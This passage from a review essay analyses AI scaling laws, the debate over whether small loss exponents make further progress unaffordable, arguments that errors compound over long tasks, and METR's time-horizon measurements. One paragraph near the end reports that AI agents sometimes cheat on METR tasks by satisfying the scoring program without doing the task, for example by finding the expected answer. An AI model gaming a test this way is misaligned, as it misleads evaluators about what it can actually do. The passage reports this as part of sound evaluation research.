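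That order is hard to explain if limited context and slow-growing scores add to the loss separately. When two power laws are added, the one with the smaller exponent falls more slowly and eventually accounts for most of the total. The language statistics give exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 for the context limit, so it should matter more in long runs than in short ones. The two-stage account works only if the context limit stops mattering as training continues, and neither theory explains why it would.

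Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text and gave each model ample size and compute, whereas Liu and colleagues followed single models through training. Training steps and the amount of text rise together in a run that never repeats text, so such a run cannot show which of them matters.

Another possibility is that the disagreement comes from the fitting. Liu and colleagues object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored irreducible loss in their data analysis, as Kaplan and colleagues had. If part of the loss is irreducible, the exponent fitted to the total is too small:

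apparent exponent = true exponent × (1 − irreducible loss / total loss)

An exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185 if 45% of the loss in the measured range were irreducible, and like 0.141 if 58% were. Ignoring irreducible loss would also lower γ, because the researchers fitted it to the total loss too. Correcting for this would raise γ and the exponent by about the same factor, so γ/(2β) could still match the exponent while both moved closer to 1/3. The match in the table is therefore weak evidence that the true exponents are as low as 0.185 and 0.141.

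Artificial languages could settle this part of the dispute, because their designers can calculate the irreducible loss exactly and choose different values of γ and β. Researchers could train the same network on several such languages and measure the exponent for each. An exponent that followed γ/(2β) would refute the claim that it is fixed, while one that stayed near 1/3 would refute the theory based on language statistics, at least for that network.

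Researchers could test the mechanisms by training one group of models on repeated text and another on new text, with the same number of steps. Liu and Gore think training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so once a collection is large and varied enough, further passes over it should keep reducing the loss. Under the other theory, repetition cannot reveal a correlation that is hidden by noise in the collection, so the gains should stop unless new text is added.

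Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, proposes a broader comparison of two network designs on two tasks. The researcher would measure how quickly each design learns the structure that matters for each task, then predict which design's loss will fall faster. If the exponents depend on both the network and the task, the faster design could differ between tasks. Wang, who works at a law school and used language models for some of the drafting and coding, has not run the experiment. The earlier work surveyed in the paper is mixed on whether exponents depend on the network. In models of the forces between atoms, for instance, changing the design altered the exponents, while other studies found that exponents stayed stable under several changes.

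### Predicting an exponent and recovering a known one

Liu and colleagues derived an exponent of 1/3 in February 2026, years after similar estimates had been published. They point out that Hestness and colleagues reported exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 for language models in 2017, and that DeepMind published 0.28 in 2022. They attribute the much lower 0.095 from Kaplan and colleagues to the lack of an irreducible loss term. That explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the better estimates existed.

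Recovering a known number is still evidence for a theory. If any exponent between 0 and 1 had seemed equally likely beforehand, a wrong theory would have had about a 9% chance of predicting a value between 0.28 and 0.37, so a match provides about 3.5 bits of evidence. But a team that tried eight wrong mechanisms would have had about an even chance of finding at least one that matched, and outsiders rarely know how many ideas a team discarded. In one case, the choice between 1/depth and 1/depth³, the researchers openly used the data to select the theory.

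Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit also recovered a known number, but it was much stronger evidence because astronomers had measured that number precisely and his theory left him nothing to adjust. The data exponent is known much less precisely, since two analyses of the same training runs gave 0.28 and 0.37.

A theory gains more credibility when it predicts something it was not designed to explain. The growth of attention scores is a good example, because it cannot be inferred from estimates of the loss exponent. The test that bypassed the output softmax is another. Sharma and Kaplan's results with other powers of the error are a third, although they concern small artificial tasks.

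Cagnetta and colleagues calculated a different exponent for each collection of text, and the fitted exponents differed between collections in the same direction as the predicted ones. That is a harder test than matching a single well-known number, but the same team measured the statistics, trained the models, and published the predictions and results together. For a true out-of-sample forecast, a team would have to publish the exponent for a new collection before anyone trained the full series of models on it.

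Even correct exponents would not be enough to predict a planned model's loss, because the Chinchilla formula has five constants and Liu and Gore's theory fixes only two. A developer would still need small training runs to find the irreducible loss and the two multiplying constants. Fixing the exponents should narrow the range of compute estimates that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, but if the exponents were slightly wrong, the narrower range would not reflect that error.

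Liu and colleagues expect the time exponent to remain 1/3 in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. They expect this because the router adds another softmax and does not remove the existing ones. Their experiments covered only networks that use all their parameters for every token, but many newer models are mixtures of experts, so others can now check the prediction.

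## The argument that small exponents make further progress unaffordable

A scaling exponent determines how much more a developer must spend to lower the loss by a given fraction. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025), specialists in computer simulation, argued from the published exponents that this expense is already too high, and that making LLMs reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

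### Loss as the error of a simulation

Engineers who simulate airflow or heat often divide space into a grid and calculate approximate values at each point. Adding points reduces the error by a predictable amount. With a common kind of one-dimensional grid, the error is proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of points, so doubling N cuts the error to a quarter. In d dimensions, the points have to cover every direction, so the error falls only as N^(−2/d). Above four dimensions, engineers usually switch to Monte Carlo methods, which average over random samples and have an error that falls as 1/√N in any number of dimensions. Cutting that error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which engineers already consider a heavy computational load.

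Coveney and Succi compared LLMs with these methods by treating the loss as the error. They took their exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, all below 0.1, and rounded them up to a "generous" 0.1. With that exponent, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources, and cutting it tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. With the unrounded compute exponent of 0.05, a tenfold cut takes 10²⁰ times the compute.

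They did not think that LLMs learn badly, given how hard the task is. A passage of 100 ten-letter words has 1,000 dimensions if each letter counts as one, and the grid method above would have an exponent below 0.1 in anything over 20 dimensions. They also did not predict a "wall", by which they meant larger models getting worse. They considered the debate about it fairly marginal, because the cost of scaling was unsustainable either way.

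Their practical evidence was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model that cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. It wrote better, but they saw no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

Coveney and Succi also suggested why the exponents are small. The layers of a network can turn ordinary bell-shaped variation into distributions with many extreme values, and averages over such distributions converge slowly. In one of their examples, reaching a given accuracy takes 10,000 times as many samples as it would with a bell curve. But they did not calculate an exponent from this mechanism, and they acknowledged that such a general analysis has little quantitative predictive power. The exponent in their argument comes from a curve that OpenAI fitted in 2020, not from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, warns that such a slope describes a limited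 range and is not a universal theorem. Kaplan and colleagues' trends spanned a little over seven orders of magnitude, and a tenfold cut in loss would require extending them by ten or twenty more.

### The twentieth power

The philosopher Toby Ord had made a related argument in January 2025. He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. On OpenAI's chart, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows that steeply. Ord cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, but he noted that they do so at every point on the curve without making it less steep.

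Ord did not conclude that developers had been foolish to scale up. Their budgets had started so small that they could afford to spend thousands of times more. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was noticeably better. A system that could replace half of human labour would also justify enormous spending. Coveney and Succi's argument leaves out these benefits. Whether further scaling is affordable depends on what developers get for the money, which a loss exponent does not measure.

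### The part of the loss that cannot fall

Both arguments are about the compute needed to reduce the total loss, part of which is irreducible. For example, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small networks to predict the next point in a random walk on a map of 8,192 points, each connected to about 13 others. Even a network that has learned the map perfectly can only give each neighbouring point a probability of about one in 13, so its loss is about 2.6, and no amount of compute could halve it.

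Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a curve to six Pythia models and found that including an irreducible loss nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. Ord had noticed the bend that an irreducible loss produces in DeepMind's Chinchilla results, but took it as a sign that returns were even worse than a power law would give. Many researchers subtract an estimate of the irreducible loss before studying how loss falls, as in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025).

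The reducible loss is therefore a fairer target. In Liu and Gore's theory, it falls with a compute exponent of one sixth, so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.18 from the Chinchilla replication, halving it takes about 50 times the compute. The table shows how much the choice of target and exponent changes the compute required.

| What has to fall | Exponent | Resources to halve it | Resources to cut it tenfold |
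|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error, one-dimensional grid | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Simulation error, Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Reducible loss, Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| Total loss, Coveney and Succi's "generous" value | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

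Ord cited an estimate that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace developers would reach 64 times the compute in three years, 1,024 times in five and about a million times in ten. That growth puts one halving of reducible loss within reach, but the next halving requires 64 times as much compute again. If a training run cost $100 million, a run that halved its reducible loss would cost $6.4 billion at the same prices, and a run that halved it again would cost about $410 billion.

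Liu and Gore expect near-term savings to come from the constants that multiply the power laws. Their example is Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters, which seems to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. Such a saving reduces the compute needed for every run, but the next halving still takes 64 times as much compute as the last.

### The reply from Succi, Coveney and Hansen

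Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answered that the argument against scaling holds despite the irreducible loss. They first objected on principle that the error of a sound simulation method disappears as its resources grow without limit, so a method that leaves some error behind is faulty. That standard suits an equation with an exact solution, but not text or the random walker, where the next step is partly unpredictable.

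They then set this objection aside and argued that progress would be too slow anyway. Their formula sets the loss at N = 1 to 1 and calls the irreducible part p:

loss = p + (1 − p) / N^α

N is the amount of data or another resource, and α is the exponent of the reducible loss. The effective exponent is the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes. It equals α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, as in the dispute over language statistics. The next table uses p = 0.1 and α = 1/3.

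| N | Total loss | Reducible loss | Reducible share of total | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 47% | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 8% | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.101 | 0.0009 | 0.9% | 0.003 |

Succi and colleagues are right that an exponent of 1/3 can turn into a very small one well before N reaches the size of modern training sets. The effect is at least as strong in real models. With the replication's constants, about 8% of Chinchilla's loss is reducible. Multiplying that share by a compute exponent of one sixth gives an effective exponent of about 0.013, well below the 0.05 that first caused alarm.

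They also used Sharma and Kaplan's relation between the exponent and 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data, to conclude that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1 and is therefore "doomed to unsustainability". The conclusion does not follow, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, and the much larger Chinchilla exponents satisfy it too.

### Slow learning or little left to learn

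A small effective exponent could mean that a model learns slowly or that it has already learned most of what it can. In the table, halving the reducible loss takes eight times the resources in every row, so by that measure learning never slows down. The effective exponent falls only because the irreducible loss makes up a growing share of the total. It is also a poor guide to the resources needed for further progress. At N = 1,000,000, it implies that halving the total loss would take nearly 90 billion times the resources, but no amount would be enough.

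A second, hypothetical model could have the same loss at N = 1,000,000 and a constant exponent of 0.028, but no irreducible loss. For a small increase in resources, the two models improve equally. With a thousand times the resources, total loss falls by 17% for the hypothetical model and by only 7% for the model in the table. That 7% is nine tenths of the reduction still possible for the model in the table, yet total loss makes it look like the worse of the two. The reply therefore mainly supports the original objection that total loss is a poor measure of progress.

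Small changes in total loss can also accompany large changes in ability. By the replication's formula, Chinchilla's total loss was only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but its reducible loss was 14% lower. Its error rate on the MMLU exam questions was 19% lower, which is much closer to the drop in reducible loss than to the drop in total loss, though one pair of models cannot establish a rule.

The weak point of this defence is that nobody knows the irreducible loss of natural language. Barkeshli and colleagues could calculate it for their random walks, but researchers have to estimate it for real text by extending the same curves they want to interpret. The reducible share of Chinchilla's loss is 13% under DeepMind's published constants and 8% under the replication's. The estimated irreducible loss may also include loss from patterns that people could predict but a particular network design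 cannot learn.

Wang notes that slow learning, a temporary shortage of data or training, and a true floor can look alike over a short range, and proposes ways to tell them apart. If longer training restores the earlier rate of improvement, the cause was temporary. If a different design reaches a lower loss on the same data, the old design was probably the limit. If several good designs level off at the same loss over a long range, irreducible randomness becomes the more likely explanation. Wang also conjectures that progress may look like a staircase, in which a new design can learn patterns that earlier ones could not, and the model learns more of them as it is scaled up.

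### From loss to reliability

Coveney and Succi drew a conclusion about scientific reliability, which loss does not measure directly. They partly conceded this by calling loss a "pseudo-metric", since zero loss may not be the best target and a slightly wrong next-word prediction is often harmless.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes the distinction more precise by defining a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum", so a model cannot predict the next token with certainty, but the program can work either way. If code is correct whenever it meets its specification, the ceiling is 100%, even though the text has irreducible loss. Formal proofs and arithmetic have the same ceiling. Many factual questions could reach it if the model received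 the missing information, but creative writing cannot, because readers disagree about what is good.

In Majumdar's survey of benchmarks, the mathematics tests that no longer clearly separated the leading models all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing tests levelled off well below the maximum. This fits his theory, although a writing score may not have a meaningful maximum. A ceiling of 100% also doesn't indicate how much it would cost to reach.

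Better numbers support a weaker version of Coveney and Succi's argument. Where only one token is correct and the model is nearly always right, its loss is almost equal to its probability of error, so error rates of 1% and 0.1% give losses of about 0.01 and 0.001. If this loss fell with the same one-sixth exponent as the average, a tenfold cut in errors would take a million times the compute. That is far less than 10²⁰, but reaching scientific standards of reliability through pre-training alone would still take a very large amount of compute. The calculation assumes that errors on these tokens follow the average over all text, which may not be true.

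### Gains from outside pre-training

AI systems have improved a great deal at mathematics and programming since July 2025, but this is only indirect evidence against Coveney and Succi's argument. Much of the improvement seems to have come from inference compute and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Loss laws for pre-training cover neither, and Coveney and Succi explicitly left reasoning models out of their analysis. They thought agents built from LLMs were highly unlikely to scale sustainably, but gave no exponent for them.

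*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* starts from the premise that researchers had no forecasting method for reinforcement learning comparable to the scaling laws for pre-training. It reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and fits S-shaped curves relating compute to performance.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare the two newer ways of using compute, inference and reinforcement learning. On the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, 100 times as much inference compute raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would typically take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.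 He read some of these figures from charts whose compute axis OpenAI had left unnumbered, so they are rough.

Increasing reinforcement learning had brought gains at little cost because developers started with so little of it. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He therefore expected most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Scores continued to rise over the following year, but companies disclose too little about their compute to show whether he was right about the cause.

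If something can check a model's answers, using more compute at inference can improve reliability with far less compute than the loss exponents suggest. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker rejects every wrong answer. Three attempts would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, so at most three times the inference compute would cut the failure rate a hundredfold. With an exponent of one-sixth, the same reduction through pre-training would take a trillion times the compute. Coveney and Succi themselves suggested a system in which an LLM proposes steps and other components evaluate them, and named Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as an example.

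Real attempts often share the same mistake, and much scientific work has no automatic checker. A proof assistant can verify a theorem, but no program can reliably tell whether an experiment addresses the right question. METR found in late 2026 that models still did worse on work requiring judgement, which suggests that their reliability on such work has improved more slowly. The laws for pre-training loss cannot show whether this slower progress is because further improvement costs too much or because developers have not yet found a good way to train for it.

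## The argument that errors compound over long tasks, and the measured trend

Coveney and Succi argued that reducing an LLM's errors takes too many resources. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that even very rare errors will ruin a long piece of work, because the model has so many chances to make one. Forecasters can compare his argument directly with a trend, because it concerns the length of task that a model can complete, which METR's time horizons measure.

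### LeCun's formula

LLMs are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and base each on the tokens before it, including their own. LeCun pictured the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token, with only some branches leading to correct answers. If each token has a probability e of leaving those branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

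(1 − e)^n

If the per-token error rate e is 0.1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. This is the same calculation as for exact-match scores on ten-token answers, applied to answers of any length.

LeCun accepted that training could reduce e but said it could not eliminate the problem. In posts reproduced in the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that a solution would require models as fluent as LLMs but not autoregressive. PPC Land reported on a seminar at New York University where he called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" in his slides and presented his own alternative, which predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

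Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, gave a more formal version of this argument. They described a task as a network of steps in which each step uses the results of earlier ones. In long multiplication, for example, the products of single digits feed into sums and carries. The models they tested did well on small problems but much worse as the number of steps grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models often relied on matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general procedure.

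They also analysed tasks that repeat one operation many times, with a probability e of error each time. A wrong intermediate result can sometimes lead back to the right one, as when the next step multiplies by zero. If the chance of returning to the right result is c at each step, the chance of being right after a very large number of steps approaches

c / (c + e)

If c is zero, the limit is zero, as in LeCun's argument. If e is 1% and c is 9%, the limit is 90%, however long the task. Dziri and colleagues considered calculations in which such recoveries are rare. A programming agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again recovers much more often, so the same formula gives a much higher limit.

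### What the argument assumes

LeCun's formula multiplies the same probability n times, which requires errors to be independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might pull a model's text back towards the truth. If a model's errors cluster in a few answers, its other answers can be correct even when they are long.

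The formula also assumes that a model cannot undo an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes systems that can check their work. If a model writes a wrong number and then corrects it, the finished answer may still be right. In that case the wrong number does not count as an error by LeCun's definition, because the output never left the tree of correct answers. His e is therefore the rate of uncorrected errors, which can be far below the rate of all errors the model makes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons partly to models becoming better at adapting to their mistakes.

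Even if both assumptions hold, the argument implies no limit on task length unless e has a lower bound. When e is small, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success is about 0.69/e, so halving e doubles that number.

| Chance of an uncorrected error per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 100 |

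If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time a person needs to do the task, METR's trend requires e, the error rate per step, to halve about every seven months. The formula allows this. It would imply a ceiling only if e could not fall below some value above zero, and LeCun's argument does not show that.

Time horizons have doubled about five times as fast as they would have if e had fallen only in proportion to the reducible loss. Each halving of that loss takes 64 times as much compute, so task length would have doubled only about every three years. Uncorrected errors must therefore have fallen for reasons that pre-training loss does not capture.

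### An experiment on long execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how length affects accuracy on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list pairing words with numbers. At each turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because every step was equally hard, any fall in accuracy had to come from the length of the task.

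The analysis started from the same mathematical relation between error and length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps a model can complete. Progress can therefore appear to slow on a benchmark of short questions while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing quickly. In the experiment, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn.

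The experiment also showed that e rises during a task, only partly because the text gets longer. When the researchers put more errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones. This is worse than LeCun assumed, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Larger models still showed the effect, but reasoning at length before answering reduced it. GPT-5, which reasons in this way, completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

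The experiment therefore supports the concern that errors compound, but not the conclusion that LLMs cannot overcome them. Adding numbers is also much simpler than the work METR tests, where an agent has to decide what to do next.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results on these tasks:

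chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't cover every job that takes a person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. The parts of a task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

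Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields. According to METR (2026), a note by one of the original paper's main authors, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

The human times are rough. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks. Errors mainly affecting the longest tasks would distort the trend, although an error that changed all the times by the same factor would not affect the doubling time. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its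 January 2026 suite.

### A year of the March 2025 trend

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, with a horizon of about an hour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The table shows the horizon that each doubling time implies for 5 February 2026, starting from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

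| Doubling time | Basis | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, models since 2019 | 3.2 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of their 95% interval | 4.2 hours |
| 143 days | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2024 on | 5.4 hours |
| 131 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2023 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 14.8 hours |
| | Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours |

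The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost four, and even the forecast from the faster pace in which Kwa and colleagues had little confidence was too low by a factor of more than two. METR fitted the last two doubling times in January 2026, when most of the rise had already happened, so they do not count as successful forecasts of it. The 89-day figure had one brief test. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. At a doubling every 89 days, that would have grown to 9.4 hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared.

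Some of the gap may come from the measurements. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, and the new tasks made recent progress look faster. On the original suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes, so a 207-day doubling implied 140 minutes by the release of Opus 4.5. METR measured 289 minutes, about twice as much, with a 95% interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The prediction lies inside that interval, so this result is much weaker evidence against the trend.

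In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting program. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve a little too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figure of 12 hours already includes this correction, but it depends on other choices. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would give Opus 4.6 about 7.8 hours. METR could not rule out that correcting errors in the human task times would lower the horizon by up to 60%, which would give 4.8 hours. None of these changes alone would bring the result down to 3.2 hours.

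Horizons kept growing exponentially, as forecast, but the forecast was less accurate about the rate. A prediction that errors would stop the growth near one hour would have been further off. In its January note, METR stands by the long-run slope and the paper's extrapolation to month-long tasks around 2030. But even doubling only every 207 days, a 12-hour horizon would reach 167 hours (one working month) in the spring of 2028, more than a year before Kwa and colleagues' central estimate.

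### Ord's half-life

Ord turned the compounding argument into a numerical prediction in May 2025. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. This chance of failing at the next moment, if the agent has not yet failed, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

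chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that tasks consist of many steps in sequence, and that agents must succeed at every one because they recover poorly from mistakes.

The model has one constant to fit, while METR's has two, and it can predict the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 19 minutes, compared with the measured 15 minutes. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

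The prediction did worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The curve METR fits accounts for part of this difference. It has only two constants, so a few careless failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR treated every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Across recent models, using other curves at most doubled the 80% horizon. Doubling the figure for Opus 4.5 would give 54 minutes, well short of the predicted 93.

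Hamilton (2026) fitted a more general formula, the Weibull curve, in which the hazard rate can change as a task goes on:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model, with a constant failure rate. The risk of failing at any given moment falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant rate. The table shows how k affects performance when the 50% horizon is 10 hours. Ord described AI agents as clustering around the table's middle value of k.

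| k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 6% |
| 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 20% |

Ord's original model was therefore too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. METR's data can't show which curve is right at 99%, so the entries for that level are mainly a warning, and companies that need 99% reliability have no measured trend to extend. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, but Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the length METR's does. According to METR, measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

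### Differences between tasks

An agent's hazard rate can appear to decline over time even when it is constant within every task, because a success curve combines tasks with different hazard rates. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of each length and 16 hours on the other half. It would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 73% at one hour would give 28% at four hours and less than 1% at 16, so the combined results look like a declining hazard rate.

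Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and METR's data suggest that it matters. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

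Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazard rates whenever β is below 1. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at the same one-hour task as on one attempt at a two-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the rate falls within each task, success on the single two-hour attempt should be more likely than success on both one-hour attempts.

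In METR's original data, Zhao found the opposite for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The median model was as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task only about 1.3 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowered these models' chance of success more than requiring them to do the task twice. The results were less consistent on the newer suite. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear effect in this direction.

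Zhao's test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data cannot confirm. The result could mean that mistakes make later failure more likely, as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. It could also mean that tasks' difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Hamilton's values of k can still describe success rates across METR's suite, but they are poor evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

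### Where the measurements run out

As models have improved, fewer of METR's tasks have remained hard enough to be informative. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the progress of 2025 took place between one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. The enlarged suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and a February progress report, METR (2026), called it nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, so a few results can change the estimate substantially.

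Cheating made the problem worse, because an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer. METR searches the records of suspicious attempts and has people review them before it decides on a score. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

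METR released an updated chart on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reported that the new task suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, put the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the horizon would by then have reached only 6.4 hours if it had doubled every 207 days, and about 33 hours if it had doubled every 3.6 months. The reported figures come through two layers of press reports and rest on a new set of tasks, but they suggest that horizons have moved further ahead of the March 2025 trend.

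Progress on ordinary research work looks slower. In the OpenAI data that Naam uses, the length of real tasks that agents complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. In METR's November tests of judgement, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The formula from *Faith and Fate* suggests one possible reason. A programming agent can learn from a failed test that something has gone wrong, which raises its chance of recovery, c. A weak philosophical judgement or a poorly chosen research question produces no such signal, so the error may remain in everything that follows. If the error rate, e, stays at 1%, lowering c from 9% to 1% cuts the long-run success rate from 90% to 50%.

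## Predictions that training text would run out

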